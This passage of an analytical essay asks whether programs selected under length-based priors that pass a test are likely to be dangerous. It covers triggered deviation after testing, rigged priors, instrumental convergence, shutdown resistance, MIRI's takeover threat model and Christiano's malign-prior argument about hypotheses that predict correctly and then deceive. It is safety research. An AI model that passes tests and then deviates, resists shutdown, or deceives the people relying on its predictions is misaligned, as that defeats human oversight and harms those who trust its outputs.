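While the agent follows the policy, every observation has the same probability under ν as under ξ. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, and ν's share stays at 1/(1+ε), which is about 99% when ε = 0.01. If the agent deviates, it gets no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it expects at most ε/(1+ε), slightly less than ε. If it follows the policy, it expects whatever the policy earns under ξ. As long as that is more than ε, the agent follows the policy and never makes the observation that could refute ν.

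The policy can be quite bad. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. An agent with the corresponding dogmatic prior sticks to the policy and averages 1/3 per bit, although guessing by coin toss would average 1/2.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior". Its machine uses random bits from the program to scramble the agent's first m actions, so that no action makes any difference to the expected rewards during a lifetime of m steps. They report upper limits on the translation costs for both of their machines, where U is the ordinary machine:

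| Prior | Bits for U to run the bad machine's programs | Bits for the bad machine to run U's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(policy) + K(ε) + a constant | −log2 ε, rounded up |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself, and the other K terms are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of m, the policy and ε. With ε = 0.01, the bottom right entry is 7 bits. If the policy is as simple as "do nothing", the number of bits in the other direction needn't be large either. But the limit for the indifference prior grows with the agent's lifetime.

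This result concerns an agent's beliefs about its environment, so it doesn't carry over directly to programs under test, where the threat of hell has no counterpart. It also gives no probability that a randomly drawn program would be dangerous. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. A pure predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so the error bound still holds, and even AIXI predicts sequences well if it maximizes only its next reward.

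What does carry over is the hypothesis whose share never changes because it agrees with its rival on everything observed. A tester who never sets the flag to 1 is in the same position as the obedient agent, and a similar construction works. Take an ordinary machine U and a 50-bit clause that makes any program behave harmfully when the flag is 1 and leaves it unchanged when the flag is 0. Build a machine that reads the start of its input as follows:

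- After a 0, it runs the rest on U with the clause added.
- After ten 1s, it runs the rest on U as it stands.
- After anything else, it produces no output.

The new machine is universal because a prefix of ten 1s lets it run any of U's programs. Any program that passes a test with the flag at 0 also passes with the clause added. The dangerous functions that pass therefore receive at least half of the weight that U gives to all functions that pass, while the harmless ones receive at most 1/1,024 of it. After any such test, however long, the odds are at least 512 to 1 that the selected function is dangerous. Translating a program from U to the new machine adds 10 bits, and translating in the other direction adds 50 bits plus some fixed overhead.

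The tester does have one advantage over AIXI, since no threat of hell discourages it from trying a realistic case with the flag at 1.

### The search for a natural machine

All of these rigged machines look contrived, and zulupineapple's case would be stronger if somebody could say exactly why. One proposal is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this merely moves the choice to the reference machine. Another difficulty is that a limit on translator length loose enough to allow ordinary programming languages would probably also allow the machine with the 50-bit clause.

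Müller tried to do without a reference machine, using the idea that unnatural computers are hard to emulate. In the example with the million-bit string, the rigged machine needs one extra bit to emulate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million to emulate the rigged one. Müller therefore considered a random walk among all universal computers. Once a computer has read one bit, the way it would handle the rest of its input defines a new computer. If both a 0 and a 1 lead to universal computers, a coin toss decides between them, and if only one of them does, the walk goes there. Such a walk should spend much more time at ordinary computers than at rigged ones. If the long-run proportions of time spent at each computer settled down, they would form a stationary distribution and could serve as natural weights. Averaging over computers with these weights would give a prior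 that doesn't depend on any one machine.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal computers. Some universal computers form an endless chain in which each emulates the next with a probability that quickly approaches one. A walk that enters the chain has a positive chance of following it forever. Müller compares this to a computer virus, because each computer in the chain emulates many slightly modified copies of itself.

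Some smaller sets of computers do have a stationary distribution, but then one has to choose the set. Müller also shows that the choice can't be unique. Applying any computable renaming of the output strings to every computer in the set produces a set whose stationary distribution is just as good. Müller concludes that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave at least this ambiguity.

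The renaming argument creates a problem for behavioural tests. If the outputs are strings that list a function's answers, one possible renaming swaps each function with the one that gives the opposite answers whenever the flag is 1. This swap has no effect on a test where the flag is always 0, but it exchanges the intended rule with the reversing one, so Müller's symmetry does not break the tie between green and grue.

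Another idea is to avoid choosing by averaging over all universal machines. Young's paper, from August 2026, works this out under the name hierarchical Solomonoff induction. It puts a "hyperprior" on machines, which gives each machine U a positive weight H(U), and defines the probability of a sequence x as

P_H(x) = the sum of H(U) × P_U(x) over all universal machines U.

Averaging the priors of different universal machines does not cancel out the machines' quirks. Young proved that every such average is itself the Solomonoff prior of a single universal machine, and that every Solomonoff prior can be written as such an average. The first half is fairly intuitive, because a machine can use its opening bits to pick another machine and then run the rest of the input on that. For the second half, Young takes an arbitrary Solomonoff prior and sets aside a small part of its weight to spread over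 all the machines. What remains is again a Solomonoff prior, so it can be one of the items in the average.

Averaging therefore gives no new kind of prior. The result depends on the choice of hyperprior instead of the choice of machine, as Young acknowledges. The method's advantage is that the weights on machines can be updated with a whole dataset of separate sequences. If the machine that generated the data had an initial weight of 2^-100, the total excess loss is less than 100 bits, whether the dataset contains ten sequences or ten million. This bound again applies to more data from the same source.

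*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, which Hutter also co-wrote, abandons the search for an absolute notion of simplicity. It proposes giving the machine access to all the information the observer already has, called the observer's "information vantage point". This could be, for instance, a snapshot of a computer's storage and the World Wide Web. The complexity of something is then the length of the shortest instruction for finding or producing it. *Hamlet* is long to write out, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who knows where to find a copy. If the observer has access to a better-suited computer, the snapshot already includes it, so the initial choice of machine matters much less.

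*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proves that another predictor can do substantially better than this one only if its code contains information about the data that the snapshot lacks. This is probably the most sensible of the proposals for somebody who wants to predict well, because it guarantees that no method they could realistically have used would have done much better. For random programs, the choice of machine becomes a choice of snapshot. Programs that people have already posted online, including malicious ones, become short. The theorem limits prediction error but does not establish whether the dangerous programs that pass a particular test outweigh the harmless ones.

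### Running every small machine

Hector Zenil, Jean-Paul Delahaye, Fernando Soler-Toscano and their colleagues ran every Turing machine of a given small size on a blank tape and counted how often each output string appeared. A machine with four states and two symbols has eight rules, and each rule can be any of 18 instructions, so there are 18^8 = 11,019,960,576 such machines. No four-state machine that halts takes more than 107 steps, so they could identify every machine that never halts. There are about 26.6 trillion five-state machines, and for these they had to rely on symmetries and a cut-off on running time.

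Regular strings, such as runs of zeros, came out much more often than irregular ones of the same length. The researchers also compared Turing machines with other simple kinds of computer, including cellular automata, which update a row of cells by a fixed local rule. The different kinds of machine gave positively correlated rankings of short strings by frequency. Nobody designed these machines to favour particular strings, so this is some evidence for zulupineapple's view that distributions nobody would call convoluted tend to agree.

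This is weak evidence about danger, however. Two rankings can be highly correlated even if the ratio between two particular strings differs enormously, and the posterior odds depend on such ratios. The invariance theorem doesn't help at this scale, because a translator between two kinds of computer is likely to be longer than the strings. The experimenters also chose which kinds of computer to run and gave every rule table of a given size the same weight, so some of the agreement may come from a shared preference for simple rules. Most importantly, these machines start from a blank tape and receive no questions. The experiments measured which strings come out, so they don't show how often a program that passes a test behaves differently once a flag changes.

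## The cat-picture test and the programs that pass it

Suppose the test is zulupineapple's set of N cat pictures. Under a length-based prior, the kind of program drawn depends first on how N compares with the length of the shortest program that can recognise cats.

### What N pictures can select

Some programs pass by luck. One kind scrambles each picture together with a fixed string of arbitrary bits, called a seed, and uses one bit of the result as the label. The labels are pseudo-random, meaning they look like coin tosses even though the same picture always gets the same label. Any particular seed gets all N pictures right with probability 2^-N. There are 2^(N+10) seeds of N + 10 bits, so about 2^10, or 1,024, of them should pass, and the chance that none does is below one in 10^400. If the scrambling code takes c bits, each lucky program is N + c + 10 bits long. The thousand or so that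 pass together have about the same weight as one program of N + c bits.

A program of K bits that really recognises cats has weight 2^-K, so

(weight of the recogniser) / (weight of the lucky programs) = 2^(N + c − K).

If the recogniser is longer than N + c bits, the lucky programs outweigh it, and they are right about half the time on new pictures.

Between these extremes are programs that recognise cats imperfectly and get the rest right by luck. Suppose a rule is wrong on a fraction e of the pictures, and a pseudo-random patch flips its answer on the same fraction. The flips exactly match the rule's errors with probability 2^(−N × H(e)), where H(e) = −e log2 e − (1−e) log2(1−e). A K-bit rule with such a patch therefore has the same weight as a program of K + c + N × H(e) bits. On new pictures the flips no longer match the errors, so the patched rule's error rate is 2e(1−e), nearly twice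 that of the rule alone when e is small.

The table gives these effective lengths, in bits, for three invented candidates, with c set at 1,000. The shortest in each column dominates.

| Candidate | 1,000 pictures | 1,000,000 pictures | Errors on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck alone | 2,000 | 1,001,000 | 50% |
| 200-bit colour rule, wrong on 20%, patched | 1,922 | 723,100 | 32% |
| 400,000-bit recogniser, wrong on 1%, patched | 401,100 | 481,800 | 2% |

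A random draw from the programs that pass a test of a thousand pictures gives the colour rule, which doesn't really recognise cats. When the test has a million pictures, the draw gives the real cat recogniser, which is then about 2^241,000 times as likely as the colour rule.

Nobody knows the length of the shortest good cat recogniser, but researchers have measured how far picture classifiers can shrink. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks whose weights could be stored in very few bits. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, took 1.2 kilobytes, or about 10,000 bits. Their network for ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, took 46.3 kilobytes, or about 380,000 bits. These figures leave out the code that turns the stored bits back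 into a network. The networks were also far from perfect, and the one for CIFAR-10 was guaranteed only to have an error rate below 58%. A program that gets every picture right would probably be longer, although better compression might shorten it again. Still, a thousand pictures look like far too few, and a million might be enough.

A million pictures help only because the labels follow a pattern. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, they could no longer find a small network that fitted them. They also give the counting argument that explains this: at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all possible ways to label N pictures can come from programs that are k bits shorter than N. So for nearly all random labellings, lucky guessing is about as good a way to pass the test as any other. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, added the size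 of a compressed network to the number of bits needed to correct its predictions, which is essentially the sum in the table. For CIFAR-10 and several other real datasets, the total was far below the number of bits needed to list the labels.

We can also bound the drawn program's error rate without guessing which programs might pass. Suppose that the test pictures are a random sample from some source and that a perfect recogniser of K bits exists. A program that is wrong on more than a fraction e of the source's pictures passes with probability at most (1−e)^N, which is less than exp(−eN). All such programs have a combined prior weight of at most one, so those that pass have a combined weight of at most exp(−eN) on average. The perfect recogniser always passes and has weight 2^-K. The drawn program is therefore very unlikely to have an error rate noticeably above 0.69 × K/N. For a 400,000-bit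 recogniser, this limit is about 28% with a million pictures and about 3% with ten million. A similar result holds for random neural networks.

### Programs that pass and then deviate

The bound applies only to pictures from the same source as the test pictures. Given any passing program p, someone can write another program that runs p unless the picture contains a trigger. For example, the new program might answer "not cat" whenever a certain date is printed in the corner. If no test picture has that date, the new program passes too.

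Suppose the instructions for this deviation take d bits, including the "if". Every passing program then has a deviating version whose weight is 2^-d times its own, and all these versions pass as well. Together they make up at least 2^-d of the posterior, which is about one part in a billion for d = 30. As with the flag in the three-bit example, more pictures without the date don't lower this minimum, but one cat picture with the date on it removes all of these programs.

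There are infinitely many triggers and infinitely many things to do when one appears, so it may seem that the deviating programs must add up to most of the posterior. The Kraft inequality, which is the rule that the weights of self-delimiting strings sum to at most one, shows that they don't. Suppose that w bits tell the machine that an addition is coming, a string a then describes the trigger and the other behaviour, and p follows. The total weight of all versions of p with one addition is

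2^-w × (the sum of 2^-|a| over all additions a) × 2^-|p| ≤ 2^-w × 2^-|p|.

If w is 10, all the additions together weigh at most 1/1,024 as much as p. Allowing additions on top of additions raises the limit only to 1/1,023. That limit covers both harmless and harmful additions, so the harmful ones alone weigh even less.

The argument holds only if the plain program is shorter than its deviating versions. That wasn't so on the rigged machine described earlier, where a single 0 brought in the harmful clause and an unmodified program needed ten 1s. The argument also doesn't count additions that a program needs in order to pass. Most importantly, it compares each passing program only with modified copies of itself. In the formula language built on y1, the shortest program that passed was the reversing rule, which went wrong without any addition.

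So on a machine where extra behaviour makes a program longer, programs with treachery added get a small but nonzero share of the posterior. P(dangerous | pass) can be large only if the shortest passing programs are dangerous. This is hard to imagine for picture labelling, because the program can only answer "cat" or "not cat". Whether a wrong answer hurts anybody depends on what people have connected to the labels.

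### Whether a passing program does the bare minimum

Zulupineapple also considered more ambitious tasks. *Against Instrumental Convergence* claims that a mind drawn at random from those that can do something useful "would most likely do nothing more than the bare minimum we required". With nothing better to do, some of the minds that pass the paperclip-factory test would then shut down, sit in an empty loop, dream of butter or write bad Harry Potter fan fiction. Zulupineapple reasoned that intelligence is the ability to solve problems and implies no particular degree of agency.

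The table shows that the part of this claim about competence is roughly right with a thousand pictures, since the typical passing program does much worse on new ones. It is wrong with a million, because the drawn program then labels new pictures nearly as well as those in the test, even though the test didn't require it to. A program that stopped labelling cats well as soon as the test ended would need extra instructions to do so, and would be another case of passing and then deviating. Under a uniform prior over functions, however, passing programs do share nothing beyond what the test selected for, as the three-bit example showed.

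It is less clear that a factory manager would be idle. A program that labels pictures has nothing to do between them, so idleness adds no bits to its length. A factory manager is more likely to be a loop that repeats the same procedure every morning, and it would keep going unless it had an extra instruction to stop.

A commenter objected that AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program from the AI company DeepMind, did not come from anything like a uniform random search over Go programs. The commenter argued that there are better ways to search, and that the most general of them use what people call convergent goals, because those help with a large class of problems. Zulupineapple answered that AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, was still a random program from the set of those that are good at Go and have the structure its makers chose, and that training did not select for instrumental convergence.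 If a random modification made the program try to get more computing power, the modified version would play against the original, gain nothing from the attempt inside the simulated game, and most likely lose and be discarded.

This argument is reasonable for modifications that take effort during training. It doesn't cover a modification that stays inactive until after training, because it loses no games. Under a length-based prior, such a modification is unlikely only because it makes the program longer, so the argument needs the Kraft limit to cover this case.

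Zulupineapple made a similar point about shutdown. An agent deliberately trained to resist being turned off in one scenario would probably overfit and resist only in that one, so Zulupineapple found it odd to expect robust resistance from training that never included shutdown. This seems right for a single scenario. With many varied scenarios, a general rule such as "stay on" would soon be shorter than a list of exceptions, which is also why a test with a million pictures selects a recogniser.

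In support, another commenter said that ordinary computers mostly compute without trying to do much in the world, and expected more intelligent ones to be weakly motivated too. Someone else replied that intuitions about the programs on a person's computer are a poor guide to what a random search would find. That reply is fair, since people wrote those programs instead of finding them by random search.

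### When planning is the shortest way to pass

The commenter who expected most competent programs to backchain, or work backwards from an outcome, argued that reasoning about causes and what would have happened otherwise lets a program learn more from its data, unless it can solve its whole domain with a lookup table. A related reply was that a program people pick to achieve something is much more likely to show instrumental convergence than one picked from all programs. Zulupineapple insisted on the difference between an AI that does X and an AI that has the goal of doing X.

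Under a length-based prior, a useful capability makes a program more likely to be drawn only if it makes the program shorter. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) examines when search would do this. A mesa-optimizer, in the paper's terms, is a program that was produced by a search and itself searches for good actions. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so searching gains nothing there. It doesn't help to classify random noise either, because there is no pattern to exploit. Search can shorten a program that has to find its way through one long maze, because a list of every turn gets longer with the maze and a general path-finding procedure does not. If the maze has 1,000 forks with two branches each, the list takes 1,000 bits, and a 600-bit path-finding routine would have 2^400 times the prior weight. The program drawn could then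 solve every maze, although the test contained only one.

The paper adds a toy model of why variety matters. Suppose that a training process has P bits of selection to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and that it costs f(x) bits to produce a program that does x bits of searching for itself. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimisation, the first part from the training process and the second from the program. One more bit of searching by the program adds 1 to this sum and takes away the extra cost divided by N. If the extra cost is 1,000 bits, searching pays once there are more than 1,000 situations. The model assumes that the cost of building a searcher doesn't depend on N, and the paper calls many of its simplifications questionable. It also expects penalties on running time to push the other way.

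A program can cope with endless variety without planning, though. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a paper from the research programme AI Safety Camp, gives the example of mazes without loops. A program can solve all of them by following the left wall, without predicting anything or having any preferences. Such a program is also likely to be shorter than a path-finding one, so it would dominate the posterior. Competence far beyond the test therefore doesn't show that a program is goal-directed.

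The same post turns the dispute into a mathematical question that closely resembles the LessWrong recipe. The procedure runs each policy in a class in many environments and discards those that perform poorly. It also discards every policy above a certain length, because giant lookup tables would otherwise survive. The question is how much "agent structure" the survivors must have, meaning a model of the world, a module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values that chooses among them. The team hoped for a theorem showing that this structure becomes inevitable as the required performance rises and the permitted length falls. It didn't find one in the few months it had, and considered it possible that some policies perform perfectly with no agent structure.

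There is a theorem about one of these parts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and picks actions in an environment with finitely many states. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can query the agent can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

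√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

For P = 1/2 and an agent with δ = 0, the estimate is within 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and within 0.01 for goals of 5,001. The method offers the agent goals of the form "achieve this or achieve that". The option it chooses must be about as likely to succeed as the other, or likelier, and enough choices narrow down P. The team also tested a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

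Their second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices don't constrain the probabilities. Labelling pictures is simpler still, because the label doesn't affect which picture comes next. Programs therefore need information about the consequences of their actions to pursue long, varied goals, but not to label pictures. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the first theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

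These theorems support half of the planning reply. They hold however the agent produces its choices, even if it looks them up in an enormous table. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent's choices can encode a model that the agent doesn't use for planning. The result also doesn't cover every factory test. A program that has to run one factory towards one target, and is never tested on other goals, might manage with a fixed schedule.

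### From chess moves to a factory

Zulupineapple's own caveat, that simple utility maximizers might be rare and still be the smallest minds that pass, is a question about lengths. Suppose that a factory test involves 10,000 decisions, each with four options of which one is acceptable. Luck passes with probability 4^-10,000, or 2^-20,000, so lucky programs weigh as much as a program of about 21,000 bits. Any passing program longer than that loses to luck, just as it would with pictures. Now compare two ways of passing honestly, again with invented numbers:

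- A set of 200 rules of thumb at 90 bits each takes 18,000 bits.
- A planner with 3,000 bits of search code, 12,000 bits describing the factory and 100 bits for its goal takes 15,100.

The planner is 2^2,900 times as likely to be drawn as the rules. But if the rules take 70 bits each, they total 14,000 bits and are 2^1,100 times as likely to be drawn as the planner. A modest change in the length of a rule therefore reverses the result, and we can't determine that length from intuition about "mindspace". Using a machine with built-in planning routines would shift the odds again.

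If the planner is the most probable passing program, its goal matters next. "Make as many paperclips as possible" may well be shorter than "fill today's order, then stop". If both goals pass and the second is 40 bits longer, the first is about a trillion times as likely. In this case the caveat seriously weakens zulupineapple's conclusion, because the most probable passing program would be a maximizer with no natural stopping point.

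Whether that maximizer is dangerous depends on what it plans over, as in the dispute about the program that plans only over chess moves. The reply that its convergence would stay within chess did not satisfy zulupineapple. In an example from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularized the thesis, a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis turns the Earth into computing hardware, and zulupineapple presumed that Bostrom would predict the same for a chess program. If limiting the program to chess were enough, the problem would be too easy to be interesting.

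The length-based prior gives some support to the limited planner. The rules of chess are short, and a description of people, power supplies and off switches would add a great many bits without improving a single move in a test made up of chess positions. Of two otherwise identical planners, the one that knows only chess is therefore far more probable. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI risk, makes a similar distinction. It describes DeepMind's AlphaGo as a very impressive reasoner whose hypotheses cover only sequences of board positions, and argues that reasoning about the physical universe means solving some problems of a different kind.

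The problem is harder than zulupineapple made it sound, because many useful tasks can't be limited in this way. If the factory test covers only belt speeds and wire stocks, a model of belts and wire is enough, and a maximizer with that model is about as harmless as the chess program. If the test also includes bargaining with suppliers, handling a strike and keeping the plant running through power cuts, the shortest program that passes may be one that understands people and electricity. The extra bits for that understanding then don't count against it, because any passing program without them would be longer. Such a program has most of what it needs to work out that being switched off reduces output. Whether it would act on this depends on its goal and on which actions it considers.

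MIRI takes this to the extreme, using plans instead of programs. It considers a plan drawn at random, weighted by length in any existing formal language, from those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. MIRI argues that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. Its reasoning is that success at something so hard usually requires capabilities that make many other dangerous things possible, and that plans are more likely to succeed if they also gather resources, including people's bodies and food, and remove potential threats, including people.

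This is a good reason to expect the dangerous share to rise with the difficulty of the task. The claim that it holds in any formal language is unproven, as is zulupineapple's claim that the choice of distribution hardly matters, and MIRI gives no estimate of how much longer a safe plan would be. Under the length-based prior, a plan 50 bits shorter than another is far more likely to be selected, whether it is the safe one or the lethal one. The cat-picture recipe is also impractical here, because while checking a picture labeller does no harm, the only sure way to learn whether such a plan succeeds is to carry it out, which might kill the people running the test.

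## A long prediction record and the reasoners inside the prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, combined Solomonoff's prior with a different test and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to zulupineapple's. Suppose an AI's camera records a long sequence of bits. A program passes if its output begins with exactly that sequence, and it may run for any length of time. The programs that pass, weighted by the prior, then predict what the camera will record next, and people use those predictions to make important decisions.

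Christiano argued that most of the posterior would probably belong to programs that simulate universes with intelligent beings in them. These beings would have produced the right bits so that they could later produce wrong ones that served their own ends. People who accept the argument call the prior "malign". *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 about the argument and its variants.

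### How a simulated universe could pass

The intended hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and reads off the camera's signal. The laws of physics may be short, but the instructions for reading off the signal are not, because they have to pick out one planet, then one sensor on it, and then specify how the light that reaches the sensor becomes bits.

The rival program simulates a different universe. Some very short programs produce complex worlds. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, and these rules are enough to build a working computer. Christiano guessed that Turing machines with only two to four states can simulate universes hospitable to life. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings will probably evolve somewhere and spread. Running for longer does not make the program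 longer, but the program also needs an output rule, such as "print the state of this cell every thousand steps".

The beings eventually work out their own physics and notice that a short program would generate it. They infer that their universe has a high weight in Solomonoff's prior, so they can influence the predictions of anyone who uses that prior by changing the cells that an output rule reads. Some of them may want this influence. Those who do simulate other universes, look for places where somebody is about to use the prior to make an important decision, and copy the data recorded there into the cells most likely to be read. When the decision arrives, they change the data.

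Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives an example with humans in the beings' position. One program simulates our universe. Every hour from the year 2100, it prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. We could control its output by moving iron. That program is too long to have much weight, but people who understood the prior would look for simpler output rules.

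The Kraft limit doesn't cover this kind of deviation. A commenter objected that a manipulative program must print a million correct bits and then switch, so it must be longer than one that prints the same bits and stays correct. Christiano replied that the program contains no instruction to switch. It specifies a simple universe, the location of a cell, an interval and a starting time, and the deception follows from what the universe's inhabitants want. By the commenter's reasoning, the shortest program for the whole universe would be longer than the shortest one for the Earth in 1997, because simulating the universe includes simulating the Earth in 1997. The commenter reread the argument and withdrew the objection.

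The argument requires only that some universe with ambitious inhabitants is simple. It doesn't need a rigged machine, unlike Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which depends on someone writing the threat of hell into the machine.

### The accounting in bits

Let I be the length in bits of the intended hypothesis, including the physics and the camera's location. For the rival, let u, o and m be the number of bits needed to specify the simulated universe, the output rule and the motive, respectively. If one civilisation in a thousand would attempt the manipulation, m is about 10 bits.

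The beings must also choose which sequence to imitate. If they drew one at random from Solomonoff's prior, they would pick ours with probability 2^-I. The rival would then take u + o + m + I bits in total, which is always more than I, so it would have little weight.

But they can do better than that. Most of the places from which a program could read data are in empty space or inside stars, where nobody is predicting anything. The beings can ignore all of these. Suppose that sequences which somebody uses for an important decision make up a fraction 2^-s of the prior. Drawing only from these makes ours 2^s times as likely, so

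cost of the rival = u + o + m + I − s,

and the rival is shorter than the intended hypothesis whenever s > u + o + m.

Christiano calls the saving s the anthropic update, because it comes from assuming that somebody is there to observe and decide. The intended hypothesis doesn't get this saving, since Solomonoff's prior makes no special allowance for data from a camera attached to a computer. The update can also include information about the universal machine, because the beings can concentrate on civilisations whose machine gives the beings' own universe a short description.

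Christiano thought that the reasoners might start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior, or 20 to 30 bits for u + o + m. In one exchange he supposed, for illustration, that one sequence in a quadrillion is worth influencing, which makes s about 50. With these figures the rival is 20 to 30 bits shorter than the intended hypothesis, so it is between a million and a billion times as likely.

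Xu made a more detailed estimate. People who compete to write the shortest possible programs have written the Game of Life in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu took the shortest, which a friend thought contained about 4 bytes of real information, and added 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for the output rule. Xu rounded the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. For the savings, Xu guessed that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that suits the beings, which is worth 20 to 30 bits, and that one decision in a thousand is important, which is worth 10 bits.

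Xu concluded that reasoners quite likely control a non-trivial part of the prior. In the formula above, though, a saving of 30 to 40 bits is too small to offset a penalty of 128. Adding Christiano's 50 bits as a separate saving would still leave the rival about 40 bits behind. With a penalty of 80 bits, the bottom of Xu's range, the rival would be roughly level, and with 8,000 bits, the top of the range, it would be too far behind to matter.

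Xu makes up the difference with another argument. Xu says that the observations needed to identify an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information, so any program that passes must be at least a million bytes long, which leaves plenty of room for a universe with reasoners. This step doesn't work as it stands, because a short program can print a megabyte of data, such as the digits of pi. The rival has to be shorter than the intended hypothesis, and we can't tell how long the intended hypothesis is from the size of the record.

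*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) discusses a different accounting by Wei Dai. Suppose the predictor's universe, Predictoria, and the manipulators' universe, Adversaria, have the same laws of physics. The intended hypothesis consists of those laws, Predictoria's starting conditions and a pointer to the planet. The rival consists of the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to a simulation of that planet. If the corresponding parts are about equally long, each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet, and Adversaria could run a trillion of these simulations.

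Wyeth doesn't accept that a trillion simulations would bring a trillion times the weight. If the simulations are otherwise alike, picking out one of them takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of having so many. But Wyeth does accept that most of Adversaria's pointer needs no extra bits, because Adversaria would only simulate planets with decision makers. Wyeth said it was "not clear" whether this saves more bits than it takes to specify Adversaria's physics.

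### Why a longer record may not help

Solomonoff's predictor makes at most K wrong guesses on the output of a K-bit program, but this bound doesn't rule out the reasoners. They predict as well as any other predictor until the decision they care about, and a single false prediction at that point uses up only one of the K errors. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one person relied on this kind of bound and another gave this reply, which seems right.

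Christiano argued that more data would favour the reasoners. Each data sequence occurs with some frequency across all the places where somebody uses the prior for an important decision. No distribution can predict those sequences better on average than one that matches these frequencies, and the reasoners try to match them. Their share of the posterior, averaged over those places, should therefore grow as the record gets longer.

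*Embedded Agency* (2019) shows how little a clean record can prove, even about short programs. It considers all programs of length L that print 1 for a while and then print 0. The longest finite wait among them is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Nobody could therefore calculate, for every L, how long a record must be to rule out a later switch to 0. The average wait is enormous too, since there are only about 2^L programs of that length.

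Wyeth gives one reason the threat should fade. The manipulators have to specify when they intervene, and only a few moments are simple to specify. Such moments become rare over time, so Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But it would learn this very slowly, and fear of Adversaria could influence its decisions for many years.

### Whether the beings can reach the output tape

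Michael Cohen, another alignment researcher, argued that such programs don't form the bulk of the prior. The simulated universe exists on the machine's work tapes, and nothing on the write-only output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants can never find out what the program prints. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, there is an equally likely machine that prints a 0.

Cohen gave an example of a machine with ten internal states and three tapes to read. It can be in 80 possible situations, and in each it can write 0, write 1 or write nothing. That makes 3^80 possible output rules, so a random guess at the whole rule carries a penalty of about 127 bits. Intelligence doesn't help the beings guess, because they have no evidence about which rule is in use. Cohen added that beings who think somebody is simulating them because their output has been right so far would have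 good reason to change nothing, since a wrong bit would end their simulation.

Christiano answered that the intended hypothesis has the same difficulty, because hardly any output rule reads the signal of one particular camera on Earth either. In the Game of Life, such a rule would have to find a piece of a moving hard drive and decode its magnetisation. The beings can choose whatever is easiest to read and can use many channels at once. They might write the message in star-sized clumps of matter, or in the most energetic events in their universe. They don't need to know the rule, as long as the rules they can influence have more weight than those that happen to read the camera. Christiano thought the camera had two minor advantages, that it comes earlier in history and that less is going on around it.

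This answers the claim that the beings' ignorance makes the attack impossible. It leaves open how much the attack costs, and here Cohen gave estimates:

| Step | Range in bits | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners emerge | 10–50 | 18 |
| The program has printed nothing before then | 10–30 | 18 |
| They guess a channel that works | 18–150 | 40 |
| They choose to send sequences that matter elsewhere | 8–35 | 15 |
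| They choose to falsify later bits | 1–12 | 5 |
| All five steps | | 96 |
| A program that selects such sequences directly | 18–100 | 30 |

The last row is Cohen's alternative. If restricting attention to important sequences is so useful, a program could do it without any reasoners, and it would then contain nothing with a reason to turn treacherous. By these guesses, that program is 66 bits shorter than the route through a civilisation, which makes it about 10^20 times as likely.

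Christiano thought the comparison was unfair. The direct program searches many worlds for important predictions, so he thought it should be compared with a program that searches many worlds for messages a civilisation has left to be found. Those messages should be easier to describe than "an important prediction". Cohen agreed that this would save many bits and lowered the third guess to 25 bits. Christiano also noted that the last two steps together imply that only one civilisation in a million tries to deceive anyone, which he called surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible".

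Neither of them proved anything about these numbers. But Cohen's table shows that the intended hypothesis can lose to something other than the reasoners, because a program that finds important data directly may be shorter than both.

### Whether the attack is worth the trouble

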